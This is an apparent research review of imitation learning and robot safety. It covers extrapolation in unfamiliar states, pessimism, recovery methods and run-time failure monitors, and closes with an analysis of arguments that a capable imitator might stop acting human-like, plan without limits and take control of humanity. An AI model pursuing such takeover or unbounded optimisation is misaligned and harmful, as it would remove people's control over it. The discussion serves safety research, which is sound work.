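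Watson and colleagues show that standard policy networks for continuous actions typically output actions at the limits of the allowed range on unfamiliar inputs, and that the resulting reward can be strongly positive or negative in arbitrary regions. Their alternative, HetStat, gives the last layer random weights with a learned mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. For features $\varphi(s)$, the action then has mean $\mu^{\top}\varphi(s)$ and variance $\varphi(s)^{\top}\Sigma\,\varphi(s)$, before a final squashing function confines it to the range from −1 to 1.

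The features are periodic functions, such as sines and cosines, of many random combinations of the previous layer's outputs. Because $\sin^2+\cos^2=1$, they have the same overall size for every input. They are also *stationary*, meaning that the similarity between the features of two inputs depends only on the difference between those inputs. For two nearby inputs, the features agree at nearly every frequency. For two distant ones, they agree at some frequencies and disagree at others, which nearly cancel, so the similarity is close to zero. What the layer has learned in the corridor therefore hardly affects its output in a distant place, where the mean returns to about zero and the spread to its starting value. The squashing function turns a starting spread of about 0.9 into a nearly uniform choice of action, which is the prior.

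Distance here is measured after several ordinary layers have processed the input. If those layers map the side room close to the corridor, the last layer will treat the side room as the corridor. Watson and colleagues pass only 12 to 48 numbers into the periodic layer because distances are less informative in many dimensions. They don't force the earlier layers to keep different states apart, but they add a correction during training that reduces stray rewards on the learner's own steps. The correction helped most when there were few demonstrations.

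### Tests in grid worlds and on robot arms

Watson and colleagues' clearest test of recovery used a small grid with one starting square, one goal and one forbidden square. They trained each method in calm conditions, with the effects of all actions known, and then added a wind that pushed the agent off course. The cloned policy, IQ-Learn and coherent imitation all matched the expert's score of 1.237 in calm conditions, but this did not predict how well they would do in the wind. There, the expert scored 0.052, coherent imitation 0.044, and both the cloned policy and IQ-Learn 0.002. However, an agent using a much cruder reward, which only separated state-action pairs in the demonstrations from all others, also scored 0.044. On this grid, knowing where actions lead and having some reward for returning to demonstrated behaviour seem to have been enough to recover.

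A bad default can also do harm when the reward is known. In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on the task's own reward, with the cloned policy as both the starting point for training and the prior. The agent's preferred policy is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{clone}}\,e^{Q/\alpha}$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the critic has correctly learned that stepping back out of the room is worth 2.2 more than going forward. If the cloned policy is uniform in the room, the robot steps back nine times as often as it goes forward. If the cloned policy instead gives forward a probability of 80% and back 4%, its twenty-to-one ratio outweighs the critic's nine-to-one, and the robot goes forward about twice as often as back.

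Palenicek and colleagues tested the stationary design on 11 manipulation tasks in which the robot gets a reward only for success, mostly with 200 demonstrations each. Replacing HetStat with a standard network clearly hurt performance in 6 of the 11 tasks. Removing the penalty for straying from the cloned policy caused complete failure in 6, and only one task, making coffee, needed both components. On a pick-and-place task, the full method needed about a million fewer practice steps than the strongest alternatives. These success rates don't show what the policies did in unfamiliar states. The stationary layer also made the policy's optimisation problem about a hundred times better conditioned, which could account for part of the benefit.

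Scherer, Watson and colleagues applied the coherent reward to a large robot model in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (ICML 2026). They first adapted π0.5 to six simulated tasks, using 200 demonstrations per task, and froze it. They then took a much smaller HetStat policy, cloned from the same demonstrations, and trained it by trial and error with the coherent reward, while the robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. The table gives median success rates in per cent. ResFit is a rival method that learns a correction to the frozen model from the task's own reward. XQC also uses the task's own reward, but with Scherer and colleagues' small cloned policy and action averaging.

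| Task | π0.5 | Coherent reward | ResFit | XQC | π0.5 with 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84 | 96 | 96 | 82 | – |
| Coffee | 78 | 98 | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Mug Cleanup | 68 | 80 | 94 | 10 | 76 |
| Threading | 14 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Nut Assembly | 22 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 54 |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98 | 100 | 98 | 12 | 100 |

The abstract reports five tasks at 90% or more, but only four of these medians reach that level. The coherent reward was the only approach that never made the base model worse, and its gain on Threading, where the arm has to insert a part precisely, was very large. On a real arm that had to push a cube along a marked track, the coherent reward reached near-perfect performance after about 28 minutes of practice. The same number of additional expert samples brought π0.5 to only about 50%. XQC had the same pretraining and data, so the difference between its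 results and those of the coherent reward must come from the reward, the penalty for straying from the cloned policy, or both.

These tasks end on success, so Scherer and colleagues subtract the highest reward found in the demonstrations from every reward to avoid survival bias. In the corridor example, the expert's action would then earn 0, other actions there −2.83, and every action in the side room −1.22. A robot that stayed in the room forever would have a value of about −122 instead of 0. The differences between immediate rewards stay the same, so the low value in unfamiliar states comes from a choice about how to handle the end of episodes and gives the agent no more information about which action is right there.

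Scherer and colleagues also compared the coherent reward on the expert's samples with the reward on samples from the robot's own runs, and found a clear separation on these tasks. But the robot's samples differ from the expert's in their states as well as their actions, so the separation may partly reflect how familiar the states are, not whether the reward can identify the expert's action. Testing that would require comparing several actions in the same state. In the recordings of Threading, π0.5 failed mainly because its path varied too much just before the insertion, and practice taught it to line up the part first. This suggests that much of the improvement happened close to demonstrated states.

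### When only the expert's values are within reach

In all these methods, the learner either practised or knew the effects of its actions. Viano and colleagues prove how badly a learner can do when it has only recordings and a network that can represent the expert's value function but perhaps not the expert's policy.

A task with three states shows the difficulty. The agent starts at a fork and turns left or right. Each turn leads to its own room with two buttons, one of which earns a reward of 1. The expert knows the correct button in both rooms, so both turns are worth 1, and it happens to always turn left. The learner has two candidate value functions, one of which is true. They differ only on which button is correct in the right-hand room.

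The recordings fit both candidates equally well, because no demonstration enters the right-hand room. Both candidates give the two turns at the fork a value of 1, so the true action gap there is zero, even though every demonstration includes the fork. An agent that derives its actions from these values alone has no reason to prefer left, so it turns right half the time. In at least one of the two versions of the task, it then presses the wrong button in the right-hand room at least half the time, which loses at least a quarter of the reward on average. More recordings of left turns would not help. Viano and colleagues prove this bound of one quarter for learners whose action probabilities depend only on combinations of candidate values. IQ-Learn and coherent imitation use policies of this form, but both normally let the learner practise, and the theorem assumes that it cannot.

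Plain cloning would solve this task by copying the left turn. The coherent reward would also favour left, since it treats the expert's habit as a preference. If the cloned policy turned left 98% of the time, left would earn +0.67 and right −3.22. Both methods depend on representing the expert's policy, which becomes hard when the habit is complicated. If there are a thousand forks and the turn that leads to the familiar room differs arbitrarily between them, the learner has to see the expert at almost every fork. For a family of two-step tasks, Viano and colleagues prove that any offline method needs a number of demonstrations at least on the order of the number of states divided by the acceptable loss, even with only two candidate value functions. With a thousand states and an acceptable loss of 0.01, that is on the order of 100,000 demonstrations.

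Their algorithm OVI avoids this by asking the expert about states that the learner reaches. It trains a policy for the first step, then for the second, and so on. At each step, it runs the policies trained so far, records the states $x_i$ where they end up, and asks the expert for an action $a_i^E$ in each. It then picks the candidate value function that maximises

$$\sum_i\left(Q(x_i,a_i^E)-\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,Q(x_i,a)\right)$$

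which is the amount by which the expert's actions beat the current policy's. Next it multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, rescales the probabilities, and repeats both updates many times.

At the fork, this sum is zero for both candidates, so the policy stays evenly split and half the practice runs enter the right-hand room. After a single answer from the expert in that room, the true candidate scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the false one 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so OVI picks the true one and learns the correct button. Viano and colleagues note that a single query outside the expert's usual states is also enough for OVI on the tasks used to prove their general lower bound.

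OVI still turns right half the time afterwards. It has learned to perform as well as the expert without learning which action the expert would take, and a zero gap at the fork is correct. Viano and colleagues measured this in a larger task of the same kind. OVI's reward approached the expert's much faster than that of DAgger, which also queries the expert but copies its actions. OVI's runs stayed the same distance from the expert's, while DAgger's runs moved closer.

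In their control tests, Viano and colleagues varied the width of the learner's network from 2 units to 64, the width of the expert's network, and repeated each test 50 times. The offline methods had ten expert runs and the interactive ones had ten rounds of queries. Cloning and DAgger did well at full width but got worse as the network narrowed, as did SPOIL, an offline method based on values. OVI still performed well at a width of 2. OVI's guarantee requires more queries for greater accuracy as well as for longer tasks. For a general set of candidate value functions, halving the acceptable loss multiplies the number of queries by 16.

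Knowing the expert's reward instead of its value function would not always be enough. Viano and colleagues prove that in tasks only two steps long, a learner with the exact reward and access to the expert can still need a number of practice runs proportional to the number of states. A value function identifies both the good states and the actions that lead to them, but the reward identifies only the states.

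### Generalising from related states

These proofs rely on tasks where the recorded states reveal nothing about the missing ones, whereas real rooms resemble each other. If a robot has learned in several rooms that steps toward a doorway are valuable, its critic may well rank the actions correctly in a room it has never visited. Similarly, the steering network that learned $-0.5x$ within one unit of the centre line gave the right command at five units, where the same formula holds. Viano and colleagues show that SPOIL succeeds offline if the expert is optimal and its states cover the task well enough, although they don't expect this condition to be easy to meet.

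The objection is right about many tasks, and it points to a drawback of stationary features. At five units from the centre line, a policy that has reverted to its prior steers at random, whereas the ordinary network steers correctly. Stationary features remove false preferences by removing nearly all preferences that come from extrapolation, including sound ones. That is probably a good trade if the robot will practise further, as in the experiments of Palenicek and colleagues, because it can at least learn where its random actions lead, but it could be a bad one if the robot has to act without further training.

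Extrapolation can also produce a large gap that favours the wrong action. When robot arms reached for a missing bottle, their strong preference for reaching had carried over from scenes that looked almost the same. When every demonstration follows the centre line exactly, a learner can't distinguish a normal robot from one with reversed steering, so any confident extrapolation is wrong for one of the two.

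A fairly simple experiment could measure how often extrapolation gets the sign right, which success rates can't show. It needs a simulated building and an expert program that can name the best action on any square. Researchers would train a critic on runs down the corridor, let the learner practise in some rooms and keep others locked. They would then place the robot on, say, 400 squares in the locked rooms, record the critic's values for the four actions on each square, and check whether the highest-valued action matches the expert's choice, counting any equally good action as correct. If each square has a single best action, a critic with no information would be right about 25% of the time, and a score above 30% would be unlikely to arise by chance.

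Two controls would help to explain a high score. The first is a baseline that copies the expert's action from the most similar recorded square. If the critic does no better than this baseline, its gap probably comes from resemblance to the corridor rather than from an estimate of consequences. The second control is to move the exit of a locked room to the opposite wall and change nothing else. A critic that has learned the value of heading for a doorway should then reverse its preference between left and right, while one that responds to the furniture should keep it. Repeating the test in rooms that look less and less like the training rooms would show whether the gap shrinks to zero, continues to favour the correct action, or strongly favours a wrong one.

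## Low values, recovery and run-time monitors as safeguards

An agent that can't tell which action is right in an unfamiliar state could at least try to avoid that state. The usual method is pessimism, in which engineers assign low values to whatever the data don't cover. The argument for pessimism is that experts avoid danger, so states missing from their demonstrations are more likely to be dangerous than the states they visited.

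### From missing to dangerous

Careful experts sometimes avoid danger through skill rather than by keeping their distance, so even a demonstrated state may be dangerous for the learner. For example, a good driver may pass a wall at speed with ten centimetres to spare, but a learner with slightly worse steering can't safely copy that.

A state's absence from the demonstrations is evidence that it is dangerous, but often weak evidence, because experts also skip states that are merely useless to them. Suppose a building has 100 squares, ten of them dangerous, and the demonstrations cover 50 safe ones. A missing square then has a 20% chance of being dangerous (10 in 50), compared with 10% for a square picked at random from the whole building. If the building has 10,000 squares, 1,000 of them dangerous, and the demonstrations still cover only 50 safe ones, the chance for a missing square is just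 10.05%. A robot that works from camera images is closer to the second case, because its demonstrations contain a tiny fraction of the images it could receive.

How low the value should be depends on the stakes. In the smaller building, suppose a missing square is worth 81 if it is harmless, like the side room ten steps from the corridor, and −100 if it is dangerous. With a 20% chance of danger, its expected value is 0.8 × 81 − 0.2 × 100, or about 45. A critic that assigns it −100 instead does no harm while the corridor is open, because the robot would choose the corridor, worth 100, either way. But if a trolley blocks the corridor and waiting is worth 0, the robot should go through the room, and the critic's low value keeps it waiting forever. Waiting would be right only if a dangerous square were worth less than about −324, for example because the robot could injure someone.

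Uniformly low values also mean an action gap of zero for a robot already in the room. A pessimistic critic can guide the robot out only if its values rise toward the door.

### A penalty that depends on the state

*Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations in Settings with Unknown Constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents SafeQIL, an algorithm based on the idea that states outside the demonstrations are probably unsafe. The agent practises in the environment and receives the task's reward, but it can't observe the penalty for breaking a safety rule. Its only evidence about safety is a set of demonstrations that break no safety rules.

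A discriminator like GAIL's estimates the probability $\varphi(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations. SafeQIL sets a safety penalty of $\log\varphi(s)$, which is about −0.1 if $\varphi$ is 0.9 and −4.6 if it is 0.01. It also mixes two training targets for each of the learner's steps. The usual target, task reward plus discounted next value, has weight $\varphi$, and a target that replaces the task reward with the penalty has weight $1-\varphi$.

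The critic might still overestimate an unfamiliar state, so SafeQIL adds an upper bound. For each state $s$ that the learner visits, the program looks up the closest demonstrated state and computes what the expert's step there is worth:

$$\hat Q(s)=r_D+\gamma\,Q(s'_D,a'_D)$$

Here $r_D$ is the task reward of that recorded step, and $s'_D$ and $a'_D$ are the expert's next state and action. (The program measures closeness by cosine similarity. The printed formula picks the smallest similarity, which would be the least similar state, but this is probably a slip.) The loss then includes

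$$(1-\varphi(s))\,\max\left(0,\;Q(s,a)-\hat Q(s)\right)^2$$

If the matched expert step has a value of 60, the penalty applies to an estimate of 75 but not to one of 40. The bound is therefore a ceiling and doesn't push values toward the bottom of the range.

The penalty is the same for every action in a state, but with practice the critic learns different values for actions that lead to different places, as it does with the coherent reward. If $\varphi$ is 0.01 throughout the side room, staying there forever is worth about −460, while the penalties for walking out in ten steps add up to about −44 before the task rewards resume. However, this method can also penalize demonstrated states. If the expert and the learner visit a state equally often, the discriminator's ideal output there is 0.5, so half the weight goes to a penalty of −0.7.

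Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks in which a small robot or car has to reach, circle, press or push something without breaking safety rules. People recorded 40 demonstrations per task by keyboard. Each method was trained with three random seeds and then run for 40 episodes. The table gives average reward and, after the slash, average safety cost. SAC is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ignores safety, and VICRL is designed to infer the hidden rules from the demonstrations.

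| Task | SafeQIL | SAC | VICRL | Human demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 5.27 / 34.22 | 27.47 / 49.15 | 21.87 / 62.97 | 11.39 / 0 |
| PointCircle2 | 27.06 / 29.28 | 58.81 / 392.20 | 26.29 / 5.49 | 24.28 / 0 |
| CarButton1 | −3.81 / 70.11 | 19.49 / 299.27 | −14.12 / 34.65 | 14.11 / 0 |
| CarPush2 | −0.62 / 57.20 | 1.50 / 245.36 | −9.05 / 55.80 | 7.46 / 0 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than SAC on every task. The gain is clearest on PointCircle2, where cost fell by more than 90% and the agent earned slightly more reward than the human demonstrators. VICRL, however, earned almost as much there at a fifth of SafeQIL's cost. On PointGoal1, cost fell by 30% but reward fell by 81%, so the cost per point of reward rose from 1.8 to 6.5. People earned twice as much reward on that task without a single violation, so a general trade-off between safety and performance doesn't explain this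 result. On both car tasks, SafeQIL's reward was negative.

The ablation on PointGoal1 also raises doubts about the bound. Without the bound, average cost was 29.02, lower than the full method's 34.22, and average reward was 4.34. The standard deviation of the cost rose from 2.71 to 14.03, which Papadopoulos and Vouros take as evidence that the bound makes training more consistent. They may well be right, but a standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. Most of the reduction in cost probably comes from the rest of the method, such as the discriminator and its penalty.

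### Staying in the data despite wrong rewards

Pessimism is standard in offline reinforcement learning, where engineers introduced it to counter extrapolation error. As a side effect, it can help agents perform well even when they are trained on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, agents trained on these rewards often outperformed both a cloned policy and the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes outperformed agents trained on the true rewards.

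The corridor shows how this can happen. Suppose each recorded step there earns 0.5, and someone flips the sign. Staying in the corridor forever is now worth −50. If the algorithm assigns −100 to anything outside the data, staying is still the best option, and the robot continues to behave sensibly under a reward that punishes it for doing so. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

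$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le 0$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and $c$ is 1 for a state-action pair outside the data and 0 for one inside it. The constraint means that the agent must never leave the data. They call this tendency a *survival instinct*.

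The constraint takes more of an action's later consequences into account than cloning does. In Li and colleagues' example grid world, an agent has to reach a key and avoid lava, and a recording ends if the agent touches lava. A cloned policy fails because it also copies the steps that led to the lava. The pessimistic agent gives those steps a low value because the data end soon after them. It chooses the key, where it can stay forever, even when the reward for the key is zero or negative.

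Whether this helps depends on how an agent must behave to stay within the data. Recordings of an optimal expert are ideal, because an agent can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Data from poor policies can also work if bad runs end early. The hopping robot's recordings have this property because a fall ends the episode, and in some of its datasets the score is almost proportional to the length of the run. In Li and colleagues' tests of about 16,000 trained agents, the most reliably pessimistic algorithms did well on such data with wrong rewards. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular algorithm that lowers the values of untried actions, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on a two-legged walking task.

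The recordings of one simulated running robot all last 1,000 steps, so survival doesn't distinguish good runs from bad ones. Agents trained on them with wrong rewards mostly did no better than cloning. More varied data also weakened the effect, because they give an agent more ways to stay within the data. In the corridor example, if the data included a hundred added recordings of a robot standing in a corner until time runs out, an agent could survive by doing the same.

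The effect that protects the agent from a wrong reward can be harmful when the data are biased toward unwanted behavior, because it also preserves that behavior under a correct reward. If the robot blocks a fire exit in every recording, correcting the reward won't stop it from doing so, since every alternative lies outside the data.

Li and colleagues also tried using the effect as a safety method. They deleted every step with a safety cost from offline versions of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and ran ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the remaining data. The resulting agents were comparable to the best specialised methods and generally had low costs, except on the circle tasks, where other methods also did poorly. The supporting theorem requires that the remaining data contain only safe states and that some safe policy can stay within those states. It gives no useful guarantee for a robot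 that a gust of wind or a passer-by has already pushed outside them.

### Finding a way back

Recovery methods train the agent to return to familiar states. Mao and colleagues do this in SCAS, a method for offline reinforcement learning, by creating artificial displacements. The program takes a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, adds random noise to $s$ to get a displaced state $\hat s$, and asks which action would lead from $\hat s$ to $s'$. A learned dynamics model $M$ predicts where each action leads. Leaving out the usual term for high Q-values, the policy minimises

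$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(V(s')-V(s))}\;\big\|M(\hat s,\pi(\hat s))-s'\big\|^2\right]$$

The exponential weight favours recorded steps that lead to more valuable states, so the agent doesn't return to just any familiar state, however bad. If $\beta$ is 5 and the next state is worth 0.2 more than the current one, the step gets 2.7 times the weight of a step that leaves the value unchanged.

The two robots in the earlier example differ only in the sign of their steering. If noise displaces one of them 0.1 from the centre line, its natural damping alone would leave it at 0.08 on the next step. SCAS should therefore learn to steer −0.08 with robot A and +0.08 with robot B, which brings either back to the centre. But the dynamics model has to match the right robot, and recordings made exactly along the centre line don't show which robot made them. SCAS therefore moves the problem of extrapolation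 from the policy to the model, which helps only if the dynamics can be inferred from the data more accurately than the right actions can.

In Mao and colleagues' benchmarks, SCAS scored a total of 810 over 12 sets of walking, hopping and running data, compared with 735 for the next best method. Its scores also fell less when they added noise to the agent's actions for up to 40 steps per episode. These tests resemble the training, which adds small random displacements and trains the agent to return in a single step. Such displacements, like small pushes during the demonstrations, don't cover the side room, and no single action leads from its far end to the corridor.

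A policy can learn longer returns to expert-like states if the recordings contain them. In *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2024) assume a few expert demonstrations and many imperfect ones. Earlier methods kept the imperfect actions that looked like the expert's, but their method, ILID, selects actions by where they lead. A discriminator finds expert-like states in the imperfect demonstrations, and the policy learns to copy the actions that came before them, with weights that limit the influence of poor ones. If a careless operator once drove into the side room and backed out, ILID can use the backing out even though no expert did it.

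The supporting theorem assumes that actions have predictable effects and that the extra data contain steps from the task's starting states to the expert's. With $S$ states, an episode of $H$ steps, $n_e$ expert runs and $n_s$ extra steps, the expected shortfall is at most

$$\frac{S\,H}{e\,(n_e+n_s)}+(\delta+1)\sqrt{\frac{S}{e\,n_e}}$$

where $e$ is Euler's number and $\delta$ is the largest difference in the expert's return between two starting states. Let $S$, $H$ and $n_e$ all be 100 and $\delta$ be 1. Without extra steps, the first term alone is about 37 of a possible 100 points. With 10,000 of them, the whole bound is about 1.6. In tests, ILID outperformed existing methods on 20 of 21 benchmarks, typically by a factor of two to five.

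Yue and colleagues justify returning to an expert-like state by comparing it with taking a random action, which is a low standard. The robot may also be able to stop, which could be safer than returning past an open stairwell. Their selection rule checks whether the actions end in an expert-like state, but not how dangerous the route was. If the imperfect recordings include ten lucky trips past the stairwell and no falls, ILID will treat the route as good.

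### Checking each action as the robot works

Engineers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a run-time monitor. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) combines such a monitor with a recovery method for a robot arm that picks up objects. The monitor scores whether the object is in view, whether the camera image resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed for a grasp. A small network weights these scores according to the phase of the task and subtracts a threshold to give a number $h$, which should be positive when nothing is wrong.

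A critic then predicts the worst score that lies ahead:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\min\left(h(s_t,a_t),\;\gamma\,Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right)$$

Ordinary Q-values sum rewards, so high rewards can offset a low one. The value here is instead close to the lowest score ahead. For example, if the scores ahead are 0.6, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.5, the value is about −0.1, although the average is 0.35. When a proposed action has a negative value, the program changes the action in small steps, each in the direction that raises the value most.

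Ahmed and Begum ran the policy about 500 times per task in a simulated copy of the workspace, with displaced objects and added noise, to learn where the arm fails. About 40% of these runs failed. In later tests on two tabletop tasks, the policy succeeded in 20–25% of runs without protection and in every run with it, including 50 per task on a real arm. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%. The critic wrongly accepted 0.84% of unsafe state-action pairs and wrongly rejected 1.58% of safe ones.

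Their comparisons give direct evidence that a low value alone doesn't identify an action that would restore safety. A second network, trained only to classify state-action pairs as safe or unsafe, detected danger almost as well as TAIL-Safe. But in the unsafe region its output had almost no slope in 97.4% of cases, and following the slope led to a safe action only 6.9% of the time. TAIL-Safe recovered in every case because Ahmed and Begum had trained its values to decrease gradually with distance from successful actions.

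The same paper tested the popular idea of training several copies of a policy and raising an alarm when their actions differ. This did barely better than chance, because the copies tended to choose the same wrong action.

How TAIL-Safe treats safe but unusual moments depends on what its training covered. When Ahmed and Begum gave the three scores fixed, equal weights, the monitor rejected every safe run, because the gripper always hides the object during a grasp, which lowers the visibility score. Learned weights solved this because the object was often hidden in the successful runs. A safe grasp of the same object in new packaging could still get a low resemblance score. Beyond the trained range of 5 centimetres and 30 degrees, the critic's predictions are unreliable and may be too high or too low.

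### A barrier learned from the expert

Control engineers often describe safety with a *barrier function* $h(s)$, which is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The function also limits how fast the robot may approach the boundary. In the simplest version, with a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1, each step has to satisfy

$$h(s')-h(s)+\kappa\,h(s)\ge 0$$

With $\kappa=0.2$, a robot at $h=1$ may drop no lower than 0.8 on the next step and 0.64 on the one after, so it has to slow down as $h$ nears zero. A robot at $h=-1$ has to climb to at least −0.8 on the next step, so the rule also requires recovery.

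In *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function from demonstrations without safety labels. They treat all the expert's data as safe and all the learner's data as unsafe, and use the left-hand side of the barrier inequality as the learner's reward. One version trains a policy on this reward, and another uses it at run time to score possible paths before the robot moves, so neither uses the function as a separate alarm.

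In tests with a small real car and four obstacle layouts, neither version with the barrier hit anything in 20 runs. The planning version reached the goal 13 times and the trained policy once. Without the barrier, the same two methods hit obstacles 6 and 10 times and never reached the goal. Zero collisions in 20 runs is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out a collision rate of up to 14%. Collision counts should also be reported with success rates, because a car that rarely reaches the goal, like the one running the trained policy, has fewer chances to crash.

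The assumption that the learner's data are unsafe is plausible early in training, when the car often drives into walls. It becomes less plausible as the learner improves, because a safe detour that no expert took still counts as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that their method can suppress safe behaviour that the demonstrations underrepresent. In simulation, adding the barrier to the planning version cut collisions from 12.3% to zero but lowered its average reward from 0.455 to 0.338.

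### Telling a failure from a surprise

A monitor that only measures distance from the demonstrations raises an alarm at anything unusual, even if it isn't a failure. Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) measured this problem in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*. Their detector, FIDeL, stores image features from normal demonstrations and compares each new camera image with the closest stored moment. It sets the alarm threshold so that normal runs rarely cross it. Dropping a soldering iron crosses the threshold, but a few loose screws on the table can cross it too.

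When Rolland and colleagues counted benign surprises as harmless on a soldering task, the share of harmless images that the detector correctly passed fell by 23 percentage points. They therefore added a vision-language model, which receives the current image, a matching demonstration image and a map of the suspicious area, and judges whether the task is in danger. With this filter, FIDeL caught 85.8% of the images that showed a failure and correctly passed 74.8% of the others, but the filter also dismissed a few real failures.

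The problem gets worse when the whole task is new. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors by the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. In simulation, three novelty-based monitors scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on tasks they had trained on, but only between 0.63 and 0.67 on tasks they hadn't. On a new task, successful runs look unfamiliar too, so unfamiliarity is a weak sign of failure.

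Bhardwaj and colleagues use progress as the signal instead. They train a linear formula that estimates what fraction of the task remains from the internal activity of the robot model π0.5. Training requires only successful runs, because the fraction remaining at step $t$ of a run of length $T$ is $1-t/T$. The alarm score is the difference between the estimated fraction and the fraction that would normally remain at that time. If successful runs last 100 steps on average, 40% should remain at step 60, so an estimate of 70% gives a score of 0.3. This monitor scored 0.91 in simulation and 0.90 on tasks missing from its training.

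The monitor makes different mistakes from a novelty detector. Loose screws shouldn't affect its score if the task advances on schedule, but a careful run that will succeed after 200 steps still has 70% left at step 60, so it gets the same score of 0.3 as a robot stuck with 70% left. The monitor can also miss failures that barely change the picture. On a real task of pouring coffee beans without spilling, it scored 0.26 at distinguishing failed moments from sound ones, which is worse than chance, though such figures are noisy with only 20 runs per task.

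All these monitors except TAIL-Safe assess what has already happened. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) adds a network that predicts the consequences of the robot's next few actions and scores the predicted outcome for signs of failure. With OpenVLA on long household tasks, ReAP's first alarm came on average 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 60% for a standard novelty detector. The average of the percentage of failures caught and the percentage of successes not flagged was 77% for ReAP and 72% for the novelty detector. With the stronger π0, the two methods were about equal on both measures. ReAP learns from successful and failed runs, and its training target for risk rises steadily through every failed run, even before anything has gone wrong. A harmless detour that is common in failed runs could therefore receive a high risk score.

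Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the robot rarely fails. At a setting that interrupts 5% of successful runs, Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor caught 64% of failures by the end of the run. If a robot fails once in a hundred runs, then over 10,000 runs the monitor would catch 64 of the 100 failures and interrupt 495 of the 9,900 successful runs, so about one alarm in nine would be real. That may be acceptable if an alarm only pauses the robot briefly and the pauses prevent accidents. But an alarm can prevent an accident only if it comes early enough, and at this setting the monitor had caught just 19% of failures by the halfway point.

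## Whether imitating trusted people keeps a capable agent safe in new situations

Engineers can build a run-time monitor only if they know what a failure looks like. Perhaps nobody knows this for an AI system much more capable than its makers, so some researchers try to make the agent safe through its training method. They argue that an agent that does only what a trustworthy person would do should be about as safe as that person. The hard cases are situations no person has faced, because neither the agent nor its makers have an example to follow.

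### An argument for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced system trained to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. The argument has three premises:

1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans who did would accept human extinction.
2. An imitator that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of any human, and easy to tell from one.
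3. Advanced imitators will probably imitate humans well.

The first premise is true, but it may reflect what people have been able to do more than what they would like to do. In 2024, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to Cohen and Hutter's paper that nobody has ever been able to control everyone else, so there are no data on what people would do with that ability. The forum member who had posted the paper replied that few people want that much power, since extra wealth matters less to someone who is already rich. The commenter disagreed, and would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take ten trillion dollars without broad consent if they could.

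This objection weakens a claim about control more than one about extinction. Both sides of the exchange were fairly confident that the vast majority of people with such power wouldn't want humanity to die out. But an imitator that behaved like a person with unlimited power could still be a tyrant. A commenter on an earlier proposal, *Just Imitate Humans?*, raises the more general concern that people, and therefore faithful imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme circumstances.

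The third premise is about accuracy, which training can measure only in recorded situations. A policy that scores perfectly in the corridor may still push against the far wall of the side room, where anyone could immediately tell it from the expert. For situations no human has faced, the premise must mean that advanced imitators make good guesses about what a human would do.

Existing systems often guess badly. Robot arms reach for bottles that aren't there, and language models invent facts about people who don't exist. These systems fail through incompetence, but taking control of humanity would require a long series of correct decisions, which an imitator that breaks down in a new situation is unlikely to make by accident. The greater danger is an imitator that stays competent but stops acting like a human. Cohen and Hutter discuss six arguments that something like this could happen, several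 of which depend on how the imitator behaves in situations missing from its training data.

### Competent but no longer human-like

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, notes that people plan, so an imitator that predicts their decisions well will presumably learn something like their planning process, but not exactly the same one. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the imitator learns to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve this goal in the best possible way" is often a shorter description than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner biased toward short descriptions might learn the first.

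Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner has to explain all its data. Nobody has ever taken over the world to make sure that nothing interferes with making tea, so the data are evidence against modeling people as optimal planners of that kind. A learner could still adopt a patchwork model, in which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect planners in a few special ones, but Cohen and Hutter consider this too cumbersome for a good learner to prefer.

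The reply works well against a planner that would seize power at the first opportunity, but less well if the simpler rule differs from human behaviour only where there are no data. Suppose a trolley sometimes blocks the corridor, and the expert has never had to wait more than two minutes for it to move. "Wait up to ten minutes, then call someone" and "wait as long as it takes" fit the recordings equally well, and the second rule is shorter without being a patchwork. Learning the second rule by mistake would do little harm here. Krueger accepts that mistakes in imitation may be relatively harmless, and says he is quite uncertain how much the problem matters.

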